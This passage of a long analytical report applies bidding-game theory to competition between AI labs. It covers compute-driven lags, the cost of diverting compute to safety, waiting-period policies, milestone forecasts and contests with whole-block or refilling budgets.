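T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√c)

If the follower has half the leader's compute, 1.83/√c is about 2.59, so T is 12 × log₂(3.59), or 22.1 months. The lag is 4.1 months, the figure Gan reports. The other rows of the table are this report's own calculations from the same formula.

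| Follower's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Arrives in month | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 37% | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 26.6 | 8.6 |
| 15% | 30.2 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 33.1 | 15.1 |

So a lab that wants to finish within three months of the leader needs about 60% of the leader's research compute. To finish within six months it needs about 37%, and within a year about 15%.

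These lags are short because compute grows so quickly. If compute stayed constant, a lab with half as much as the leader would take √2 times as long and finish 7.5 months later. When compute doubles every six months, that lab always has as much as the leader had six months earlier. It is therefore at most six months behind, and somewhat less because it also makes progress during the first six months.

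With a budget equal to her rival's, Anna can guarantee herself only one win in nine equal all-pay stages. But if compute determines the speed of progress, 37% of the rival's compute keeps her within six months of the rival throughout.

A lab can reach the milestone only a few months after the leader and still be far less capable when the leader gets there. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the milestone. The leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1. By Gan's equations, a lab with half the compute is only at 0.44 when the leader finishes, and it reaches the milestone 4.1 months later. How much those four months matter depends on what the leader can do in them with models that outperform every human scientist.

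A lab with more compute may not arrive first if its rival starts ahead. Suppose Ben has already done the work that will take Anna her first six months. He then needs about 60% of her compute to finish at the same time as her. If his head start is worth only three months of her work, he needs about 80%.

### What a month's lead is worth

Every lab in Gan's model can reach the milestone, but only one wins the prize of commercial leadership. Arriving first improves a lab's chances but doesn't guarantee the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

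Applied to a race between two labs, this rule gives the follower the following chances.

| Follower's research compute | Lag in months | Leader's odds against the follower | Follower's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.25 to 1 | 44% |
| 50% | 4.1 | 1.36 to 1 | 42% |
| 25% | 8.6 | 1.9 to 1 | 34% |
| 10% | 15.1 | 3.1 to 1 | 24% |

Gan assumes that every lab keeps its own business even if it loses the prize, and with three labs the prize is worth three times as much as one such business. A lab with a tenth of the research compute of each of two equal rivals has about a 14% chance of the prize. Counting its business, it can expect about 70% of what it would get if all three had equal compute, before allowing for the later date and the risk of catastrophe.

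These odds are much less reliable than the lags. Gan sets the 1.08 at the value that would lead three competing labs to put half of their compute into capability research, rather than estimating it from how markets have rewarded early arrivals. In the model, this speed carries a 75% probability of a catastrophe that wipes out every lab's business. Labs would choose it only if speed were very attractive for other reasons, and Gan's model attributes most of that attraction to the prize.

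If the probability of catastrophe were 25%, a much weaker attraction would explain the same speed. Gan's equations then imply that a month's lead multiplies the odds by only about 1.01, and a year's lead by 1.12. A lab with a tenth of its only rival's compute would have a 46% chance of winning the prize instead of 24%.

The result also depends on the assumed size of the prize, which is half of the industry's total value in the baseline. If it were a quarter, a month's lead would have to multiply the odds by 1.16 to make labs race as fast.

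As the reward for reaching the milestone early grows without limit, the first lab to reach it wins the prize almost every time, so a nine-day lag would hurt a lab as much as a nine-month lag.

### Changing the assumptions

Gan makes clear that the inputs are for a scenario and are not estimates of any actual lab's progress. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, and it gives a small chance that the stretch takes many years. The elasticity and the growth of compute are assumptions.

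The next table, also calculated for this report, changes one input at a time. Changing the elasticity also changes the growth rate of research capacity, which equals the elasticity times the growth rate of compute.

| | Lag with half the compute | With a quarter | With a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.1 months | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Elasticity of 0.25 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
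| Leader takes 9 months | 2.7 | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| Leader takes 36 months | 5.4 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months | 5.4 | 11.8 | 21.8 |

Raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 1 roughly doubles the lag. It can't do much more, because when compute doubles every six months, a lab with half its rival's compute never falls more than six months behind, whatever the elasticity. This maximum lag is longer if compute grows more slowly. The growth rate of compute therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity for a lab that is far behind.

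Elasticity may rise during the race. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes a speed advantage, which in Gan's terms would mean a higher elasticity. The lags would then move toward those in the third row.

Parrack compares countries, and estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. If each country's compute belonged to a single lab, and both labs spent the same share on research, the baseline formula would give a lag of about 14 months. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. If three American labs each had a third of their country's compute and one Chinese lab had all of China's, each American lab would have three times as much as the Chinese lab, and the lag would be under seven months. As in the contests with several players, the division of the compute matters as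 well as the total.

The formula also leaves out luck, because Gan uses a fixed arrival date for each level of research compute, without random breakthroughs. If two labs have nearly equal compute, a single good idea could easily save the trailing lab more than its nine-day lag, but at a ratio of ten to one the idea would have to save more than a year for that lab to get ahead.

This calculation also assumes that neither lab copies anything from the other. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then reach the milestone together, and having more compute no longer puts any lab ahead. If a follower could instead copy everything after three months, it would never be more than three months behind, however little compute it had. The lags in the tables are therefore probably too long for labs that can learn from the leader's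 publications or train on its models' output (distillation).

### Compute given up for safety

We can use the same reasoning to estimate how far a lab falls behind when it diverts compute to safety, which depends on where the compute comes from. In the companion paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not.

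Suppose a lab doubles its safety research from 5% to 10% of its compute. If it takes the extra compute from serving customers, it reaches the milestone on the same date. If it instead cuts capability research from 50% to 45%, the formula gives a delay of about 18 days. Against one evenly matched rival, that delay would lower its chance of commercial leadership from 50% to about 49% under Gan's prize rule.

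The companion paper also suggests that a lab can do a lot for safety without slowing down. If the lab limits how much service customers can lose and does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. This is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

Anthropic recently gave up some speed by delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects stopping AI development but argues that labs need to slow down enough to develop it safely. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining won't begin until at least January.

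The delay was to last at least six weeks from November, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and was not responding to an incident. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

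Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week delay in training postpones later capabilities by much less than six weeks, which would make that comparison unfair. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

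Gan's formula helps explain why the figure is so small. If a lab stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the 18 months, it would reach the milestone only about 15 days late, because its compute would keep growing during the stop. If it stopped just before the milestone, it would lose almost the full six weeks.

The formula gives a delay of about two to three days if a lab loses between a quarter and a third of its research compute for the first six weeks. If the lab lost only a tenth, which is the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to final training runs in 2024, the delay would be less than a day. But the formula treats all research compute alike. If much of a lab's later work has to wait for one new model, delaying that model could set the lab back by more than the formula gives.

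The lab may also give up no compute at all. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would use the delay for post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model behaves. In that case the delay would change the order of the work more than the amount. It's unclear from the published passage whether this happened.

Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research, may matter more for the race. The wait recurs with each new model, whereas the training run is postponed only once. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the takeoff, the period of rapid progress in Gan's model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

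Amodei proposes that the law should require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first of those milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results from the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Research continues during the wait because the lab keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

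A limit on research compute has a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes shifting compute from capability research to customers and safety. It estimates that capping capability research at 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. In the paper's example of a compute disclosure, the lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 64% to 15%.

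The two figures are reasonably close, but they aren't independent evidence, because Gan took several of the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean published their estimate.

The effect of such a cap depends greatly on whether one lab accepts it or all of them do. A lab that made this cut alone would fall nine months behind a rival it had been level with, and by Gan's prize rule its chance of commercial leadership would drop to about a third. If all labs accepted the cap, two level labs would stay level. A lab that already had half the leader's compute would lag by 4.9 months instead of 4.1, because the race would last longer and the difference in compute would have more time to widen the gap.

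### How rivals divide their resources

So far the follower's compute has been a given fraction of the leader's. In practice, each lab decides how much compute to use for speed, and its decision may depend on its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe.

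More resources per company always bring AGI sooner in this model, as they do in Gan's. Their effect on risk depends on how many companies are competing. When there are few, companies with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed, and the risk may fall. Above a critical number of companies, more resources increase the risk.

If more companies split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and takes more risk. A lab that compares its compute with a rival's may therefore misjudge the lag between them if it assumes both will keep dividing their compute as they do now.

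Below the critical number, companies race because they expect to gain from reaching AGI, but above it they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In Konrad and Kovenock's races, by contrast, a player who gives up avoids any further loss.

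Gan's results on the number of labs are consistent with this, although each lab in that model keeps its own compute when others enter. Two labs put 11% of their compute into capability research and reach the milestone in 27.7 months. Three labs put in 50% and take 18 months. Four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and take 14.6 months. The risk also rises with each added lab.

The two models differ more on what happens when one lab slows down. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to slower and safer work, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small cut by slowing down or by speeding up. With only two labs, the other always slows down at least a little. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps anyway, and with four,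 only if it is worth more than eight times that business.

In Gan's baseline with three labs, larger cuts by one lab do lead its rivals to slow down, but not by much. If one lab reduces its capability research from 50% to 10% of its compute, the others cut theirs from 50% to 46%. By the formula, the restrained lab is then almost ten months behind them, and its chance of the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three labs made the same cut, that probability would fall to 52%, and no lab would fall behind the others.

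## Unequal stages and a single decisive stage

In Gan's model every lab can pass every milestone, so no stage has a loser. If instead only the first lab to reach a milestone gains from it, each stage has one winner again. But some milestones may matter more than others, or a single one might settle the whole race.

Cheng and colleagues note that their method extends to stages of different values, but they work out only stages worth one point or nothing. In 2019, Avni and colleagues proved a more general theorem for all-pay games, which gives a threshold for any contest that we can draw as a map.

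### Drawing the contest as a map

Each point on the map is a position, which records the score and the stages still to come, but not the budgets. Two arrows lead from each position, one to the next position if Anna wins the next stage and one to the next position if Ben does. At the endpoints, either Anna or Ben has won the whole contest.

Let T be Anna's threshold at some position, T⁻ her threshold after winning the next stage, and T⁺ her threshold after losing it. The theorem is

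T = T⁻ + 1 − T⁻/T⁺

At an endpoint, T is 0 if Anna has won and infinite if Ben has. Anna's safe bid is now (1 − T⁻/T⁺) times Ben's budget. As before, it leaves her with exactly the ratio she needs at the next position.

With equal stages, the position is the pair (i, j) of wins each side still needs. A win leads to (i − 1, j) and a loss to (i, j − 1), and with these transitions the theorem becomes the equal-stage recurrence. The argument for the theorem does not depend on these particular transitions.

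Avni and colleagues show that a budget below Anna's threshold isn't enough by giving Ben a random plan. Half the time he bids nothing, and otherwise he picks a random amount up to Anna's safe bid. If she bids the safe amount or more, he may have bid nothing, and she has spent too much. If she bids less, he may have bid slightly more than she did. Either way, there is some chance that she is still below her threshold at the next position, and the same reasoning applies at each position until the end.

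Three kinds of stage are especially easy to calculate:

- If a win would end the contest in Anna's favor, T is 1, whatever happens after a loss.
- If a loss would end it in Ben's favor, T is T⁻ + 1.
- If the stage makes no difference, so that T⁻ and T⁺ are equal, T is the same as both and Anna bids nothing.

In some games the winner of a stage also chooses where to go next. T⁻ is then the lowest threshold Anna can reach, and T⁺ is the highest one Ben can reach. In all-pay tic-tac-toe, for example, the higher bidder chooses a square. Anna's threshold of about 1.65 (exactly 51/31) is also the least she needs to guarantee a draw. If Ben wins the first bidding, he does better by taking a corner than by taking the center, which surprised Avni and colleagues.

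### One large stage among small ones

Suppose four stages are worth 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, and the first player to reach three points wins. If the two-point stage comes last, we can find the thresholds by working backward from it.

| Next stage | Score, Anna–Ben | T⁻ (Anna wins it) | T⁺ (Ben wins it) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2 points) | 2–1 or 1–2 | 0 | ∞ | 1 |
| Third | 2–0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
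| Third | 1–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0–2 | 1 | ∞ | 2 |
| Second | 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0–1 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| First | 0–0 | 1 | 3/2 | 4/3 |

Anna therefore needs 4/3 of Ben's budget. She needs the same ratio if the large stage comes third, because the thresholds after two stages are the same as in the table.

If the large stage comes second, whoever won the first stage can win the contest by winning the large one too. Anna's threshold after winning the first stage is 1. If she loses it, she has to win the large stage and then one of the last two, so her threshold is 1 + 1 = 2. Her threshold at the start is 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 3/2.

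Suppose the large stage comes first. If Anna wins it, she needs only one of the three small stages, and her threshold is 1. If she loses it, she must win all three, and her threshold is 3. Her threshold at the start of the contest is therefore 1 + 1 − 1/3, or 5/3.

The order of the stages matters because a losing bid hurts Anna only by leaving her less money for later stages. Suppose Ben has 300. If the large stage is last, Anna needs 400, and she bids 100 on each small stage until she wins one. If Ben outbids her, they both lose 100, so she has 100 less to match in the large stage. Once she wins a small stage, she ignores the others and saves the rest of her money for the large one, where she can bid all of it because no stages follow.

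When the large stage comes first, Anna has to bid 200 while Ben still has his whole budget. He can let her win and keep his 300 for the small stages, so she needs another 300 to be sure of winning one of them. If she had started with 400, she would have only 200 left, and he could outbid her three times.

A stage's point value matters only if it changes which combinations of stage wins are enough to win the contest. The next table divides five points among the stages in different ways, with three points still needed to win.

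| Points, in order | All-pay threshold |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 3/2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 2 | 4/3 |
| 2, 2, 1 in any order | 3/2 |
| 3, 1, 1 in any order | 1 |

If three stages are worth 2, 2 and 1 points, winning any two is enough, so the contest is the same as one with three equal stages. If they are worth 3, 1 and 1, whoever wins the 3-point stage wins the contest, so both players should ignore the other two.

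Under first-price rules, the threshold is 1 in every row. Anna can guarantee a win above the threshold, and Ben can below it (Avni and colleagues, 2018). If both players face the same task, the richer one must be able to guarantee a win, whatever the stages are worth and whatever their order. Order matters under all-pay rules only because players also pay for the stages they lose.

### Contests without a fixed length

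A map can also contain loops. For example, if the first player to get two stages ahead wins, as in tennis after deuce, the score can return to level any number of times.

When Anna is one ahead, another win ends the contest and her threshold is 1. When she is one behind, another loss ends it, and her threshold is one more than when the score is level. If x is her threshold at a level score, the theorem gives

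x = 1 + 1 − 1/(x + 1)

which simplifies to x² = x + 1. The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62, the golden ratio. Anna opens by bidding about 62% of Ben's budget.

Avni and colleagues prove that all-pay thresholds can be irrational, meaning no fraction expresses them exactly, and this contest is a simple case. The golden ratio also appears in a first-price example in their 2018 paper. That example amounts to a contest won by the first player to win two stages in a row, and the player who loses the first stage then needs about 1.62 times the rival's budget.

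Loops make the calculation harder. On a map without loops, we can work back from the endpoints, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the map. With loops there is no last stage to start from, so we have to solve equations for several positions at once. Avni and colleagues' best method for the general case may take a very long time on large maps.

### What counts as winning

For a race to a milestone, the rule for winning may matter more than the weight of each stage. Avni, Henzinger and Žikelić (2019), in *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games*, state the first-price rule in terms of each player's share of the combined budget. Converted to budget ratios, with F for the first-price threshold, it becomes

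F = F⁺ × (1 + F⁻)/(1 + F⁺)

Applying both rules to a contest of four stages gives the following thresholds. In each row, Ben wins if Anna falls short.

| What Anna has to win | All-pay | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Any one stage | 1 | 0.25 |
| The last stage only | 1 | 1 |
| The last stage and at least one other | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Any three stages | 2 | 1.5 |
| All four stages | 4 | 4 |

When Anna needs only one win, having four chances doesn't lower her all-pay threshold, because a slightly richer rival can outbid her every time. Under first-price rules, a losing bid costs her nothing, so she needs only 1/n of Ben's budget in a contest of n stages.

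If only the last stage counts, both players should save everything for it, and a budget equal to Ben's is enough under either rule.

If Anna has to win all n stages, she has to match Ben's whole budget each time, so she needs n times his budget under either rule. Avni and colleagues also compare a rule under which the winner of a stage pays the loser, and the required ratio is then much larger. If Ben starts with 1, each payment doubles his budget, so Anna has to bid 1, 2, 4 and 8 to win four stages in a row, for a total of 15.

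A player who doesn't know the winning rule may have to prepare for the most demanding one. Suppose one of four all-pay stages decides the contest, but nobody finds out which until after the bidding. To be certain of victory, Anna must win every stage up to and including the decisive one, so she needs four times Ben's budget. If both players learned which stage was decisive just before bidding on it, a budget equal to Ben's would be enough.

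Not knowing the order of the stages adds less to the budget Anna needs. If one stage is worth two points and three are worth one point each, and Anna learns each stage's value before she bids on it, 5/3 of Ben's budget is enough for any order. That is at most a quarter more than she would need if she knew the order from the start.

### Published milestones as a map

To use these results, an AI lab would have to know the map in advance. The AI Futures Project provides a good test, because it publishes forecasts for a sequence of milestones and revises them every few months. Its 2026 updates include four:

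1. Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
3. Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.
4. Superintelligence.

The forecast dates have moved a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, he gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November all the forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

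They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They took it to mean that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

The group has also graded *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. In November, however, the group estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

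A threshold depends on the order of the stages, not their dates, so a wrong date doesn't change it. The order of these four milestones also looks fairly reliable, mostly because of how the group defines them. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks can also write code and do research.

It is harder to say who has won a stage, because two labs could each come first by a different measure. The group's earlier forecasts began with the Superhuman Coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The group first tied the Automated Coder to the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what task length would correspond to that milestone. They added two other measures, how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers and how much revenue the company earns.

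The list also leaves out what a lab gains by reaching a milestone first and what its rival loses, and the required budget depends on these gains and losses. If only the first lab to reach superintelligence gains anything, a lab needs the same budget as its rival. If it has to be first to all four milestones, it needs four times its rival's budget. If one milestone is worth two points, the others are worth one each, and three points win, it needs 5/3 of its rival's budget when the two-point milestone is the Automated Coder, 3/2 when it is the Superhuman AI Researcher, and 4/3 when it is either of the last two.

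Lifland and colleagues' November update contains arguments for both a large and a small weight on the second milestone. A company could use automated researchers to build still better AI, which would help it in every later stage. But Lifland and colleagues also warn that if an American company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. The winner's lead might then be short.

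The theorem can also cover contests where winning one stage helps in later ones, if we know how large the help is. Suppose two wins are enough, and whoever wins the first stage gets twice as much from each unit of money afterward. Anna's threshold after a win falls from 1 to 1/2, and after a loss it rises from 2 to 4. Her threshold at the start is 1/2 + 1 − 1/8, or about 1.38, compared with 1.5 without the advantage. As the advantage grows, her starting threshold approaches 1, because the first stage comes close to deciding the contest.

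Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that AI agents are already accelerating experiments across OpenAI's research teams. But a rival with similar agents gets a similar benefit, so only the difference between the two labs' benefits would count as an advantage from winning the stage.

OpenAI has set its own milestones. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a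 few days.

So a lab can sometimes predict one of its own milestones almost a year ahead. But OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result itself, and nothing in the definition prevents another lab from building its own intern. The announcement shows OpenAI's own progress, but a description of the contest would also have to include what its rivals lost when OpenAI reached the milestone.

Any such map may also omit stages. Halstead warns in the August update that real AI research has "many more steps and interacting stages" than the group's model. How much a missing stage matters depends on the winning rule. If a lab has to win every stage, each omitted stage raises its threshold by an amount equal to the rival's budget. If it needs a simple majority of equal stages, its threshold stays below twice the rival's budget however many stages there are.

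In any all-pay map that Ben can win by taking every stage, Anna's threshold is at least 1, as with equal stages. It is at most the largest number of stages that could remain, because she can bid Ben's whole budget in each of them. In a race through four milestones, a lab without a map therefore knows only that the ratio it needs is between 1 and 4.

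## Large indivisible investments and budgets that refill

The thresholds so far assume that players can bid any amount and that they start with all the money they will ever have. AI labs fit neither assumption well, because they add much of their compute in large data centers and the income from one model helps pay for the next.

### Bidding in whole blocks

In an all-pay contest to two wins, Anna needs 1.5 times Ben's budget if bids can be any size. Suppose instead that they can bid only whole blocks, each of which might be a year's use of one large data center. If Ben has one block, Anna needs no blocks if she wins ties and three if he does.

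If ties go to Anna, she bids zero in every stage. Ben can beat a bid of zero only by using his single block, so he wins at most one stage.

If ties go to Ben, Anna needs three blocks and bids one in each stage. Ben can match her only once, so she wins the other two. Two blocks aren't enough. If she wins the first stage with one while Ben bids nothing, he can match her last block in the second stage. Neither has anything left for the third, so Ben wins both of those stages on ties.

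With two blocks and sealed bids, Anna's best plan is to open with zero a third of the time and with one block otherwise, which gives her a one-third chance of winning the contest. She cannot win if she has only one block, and she is certain to win if she has three.

If Ben has two blocks, Anna needs two when she wins ties. She opens with one.

- If Ben outbids her, he has nothing left, and she wins the other two stages on ties.
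- If he bids nothing, she needs one more win and bids her last block. Ben has to spend both of his to beat it, and she wins the last stage on a tie.

When Ben wins ties, Anna needs five blocks and opens with two.

- If Ben matches her, he has nothing left, and she wins the other two stages with one block each.
- If he bids nothing, she has three left and can outbid his two.

| Ben's blocks | Anna needs, if she wins ties | Ratio | Anna needs, if Ben wins ties | Ratio |
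|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 149 | 1.49 | 152 | 1.52 |

The difference between the two tie rules is always three blocks, because a player who loses ties can make up for it by bidding one extra block in each of the three stages. Three blocks are three times Ben's budget if he has one block but only 3% of it if he has 100, so both ratios approach 1.5 as the blocks get smaller.

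If two labs put equally large clusters of chips into the same stage, something other than compute, such as better algorithms, must decide which lab wins it. These other advantages matter more when each lab has fewer clusters.

### What theorists know about whole bids

The figures above come from working backward through the contest, since there is no published formula for this case. Avni, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachability Poorman Discrete-Bidding Games* that nobody had yet studied all-pay games with whole-number bids in which the money leaves the game. They solved the first-price version, with ties going to Anna.

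Under their rule for a contest to a fixed number of wins, the number of blocks Anna needs is Ben's blocks divided by the number of wins he needs, rounded down, then multiplied by the number of wins she needs. In a best-of-seven contest, each player needs four wins. If Ben has seven blocks, he can't bid two blocks four times, so Anna can bid one each time and needs only four in total. If he has eight, she needs eight. Ben's extra block doubles what she needs, whereas if players could bid fractions of a block, her requirement would rise only from seven to eight.

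Avni and colleagues prove that, in any first-price contest with a limited number of stages, requiring bids in whole blocks never raises Anna's threshold when she wins ties. It can lower her threshold by at most the smooth ratio times the maximum number of stages. This bound doesn't depend on the budgets, so the ratio she needs approaches the smooth one as the budgets grow. The exact thresholds follow a repeating pattern that can be long. In one example, it repeats each time Ben's budget grows by 45 blocks and Anna's threshold by 32.

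Other tie rules can leave both players without a guarantee. *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games* (2019) shows that this can happen when the right to win ties alternates between the players. In *Computing Threshold Budgets in Discrete-Bidding Games* (2022), the holder of this right can either win a tie and pass the right to the other player, or lose the tie and keep it. The right therefore has value, and *Discrete bidding games* (2008) includes it along with the chips when calculating what a player needs.

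Menz, Wang and Xie studied all-pay games in *Discrete All-Pay Bidding Games* (2015), where players bid whole chips and pay their bids to each other. They found that players usually have to bid at random, as in all-pay contests where bids can be any amount. If an extra chip always helps, the player who loses ties can use the other's probabilities in reverse order. For example, if the player who wins ties should bid 0, 1 and 2 chips with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the other can bid them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The player who loses ties therefore bids more on average.

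### Money that arrives during the contest

A lab can't save unused chip-hours, but it can save money and sign contracts for future compute. We can see how much this matters in the earlier all-pay contest to two wins, where bids can be any size and Anna wins ties. Ben gets 300 in every case.

| How both players get their money | Total Anna needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 450 | 1.5 |
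| Equal payments before each stage, with saving | 400 | 1.33 |
| Equal payments before each stage, without saving | 300 | 1 |

If neither player can save, Anna needs only 100 per stage, because Ben can never bid more than that, even if he gives up an earlier stage.

If they can save, Anna needs about 133 per stage. She bids 100 in the first stage, which is all Ben has. If he bids nothing, he has 200 for the second stage and she has 167, all of which she bids. Ben can win that stage only by spending just as much, which leaves him with 33. After the next payment, each has 133 for the last stage, and Anna wins the tie.

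The ratio of 1 holds only if Anna has at least as much as Ben in every stage. She can fall short in some stages because of when large data centers open. Suppose Anna's compute over three stages is 100, 100 and 250, while Ben's is 120, 120 and 150. She has 15% more in total, but if neither can save, Ben can win the first two stages and the contest.

*Bidding Games with Charging* (Avni, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study bidding games in which budgets refill. In one of its examples, Anna has to win two stages in a row and receives a fixed payment of 0.5 before the second. This payment makes the budget ratio depend on the size of the budgets.

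- If Ben has 1, she needs 1.5. She spends 1 to win the first stage, and the payment brings her remaining 0.5 back up to 1.
- If Ben has 2, she needs 3.5, because she has to spend 2 in the first stage and have 2 again for the second.

The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. It approaches 2, the ratio without any payment, as the budgets grow.

A single ratio exists if the payment grows in proportion to the budgets. If Anna instead receives half of all the money still in the game, she needs 4/3 of Ben's budget, whatever its size. For example, if she has 4 and Ben has 3, she spends 3 and has 1 left. She and Ben then have 4 between them, so she receives 2 and enters the second stage with 3, the same as Ben. Similarly, if each lab's new funding grows in proportion to the money in the industry, a ratio can still describe their positions. A fixed sum from an investor makes more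 difference when both labs are small.

Refilling can also change which move is best. In another of their examples, a player with little money should first go to a position that refills the budget, while a richer player can go straight for the target. A lab short of money might likewise do better to build a product it can sell before pursuing a more ambitious model. Avni and colleagues prove that thresholds still exist in such games, but they can be harder to calculate. Their results cover games in which only the winner of a stage pays.

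Income may also depend on who wins. Suppose Ben starts the all-pay contest to two wins with 300, and the winner of the first stage earns 60. Anna then needs 480, compared with 450 without this income, and she opens with 240.

- If she wins, she has 300, including the income. This is enough for her second win, because Ben also has 300.
- If Ben outbids her, he has 120, including the income, and she has 240. She can match his 120 twice.

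The income raises Anna's threshold because Ben might earn it, and she would then have to match the extra money in two stages. If the income is more than 100, she does better to bid 300 at the start to make sure she earns it herself. She then needs 600 minus the income, which is 400 if the income is 200.

Customers already pay for a growing part of at least one lab's compute. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, these costs were 55% of revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance.

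This income isn't secure. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to persuade more of them to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

### Large sites and small ones

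Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity over the coming years, as 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛* ("The arms race before the IPO"). If each block is one gigawatt, that is about 15 blocks. Against a rival with 15 blocks, the threshold in a contest to two wins is between 1.4 and 1.6, so block size wouldn't matter much over the whole period. But a lab may open only a few such sites in any one year, and a single delay could change that year's ratio a lot.

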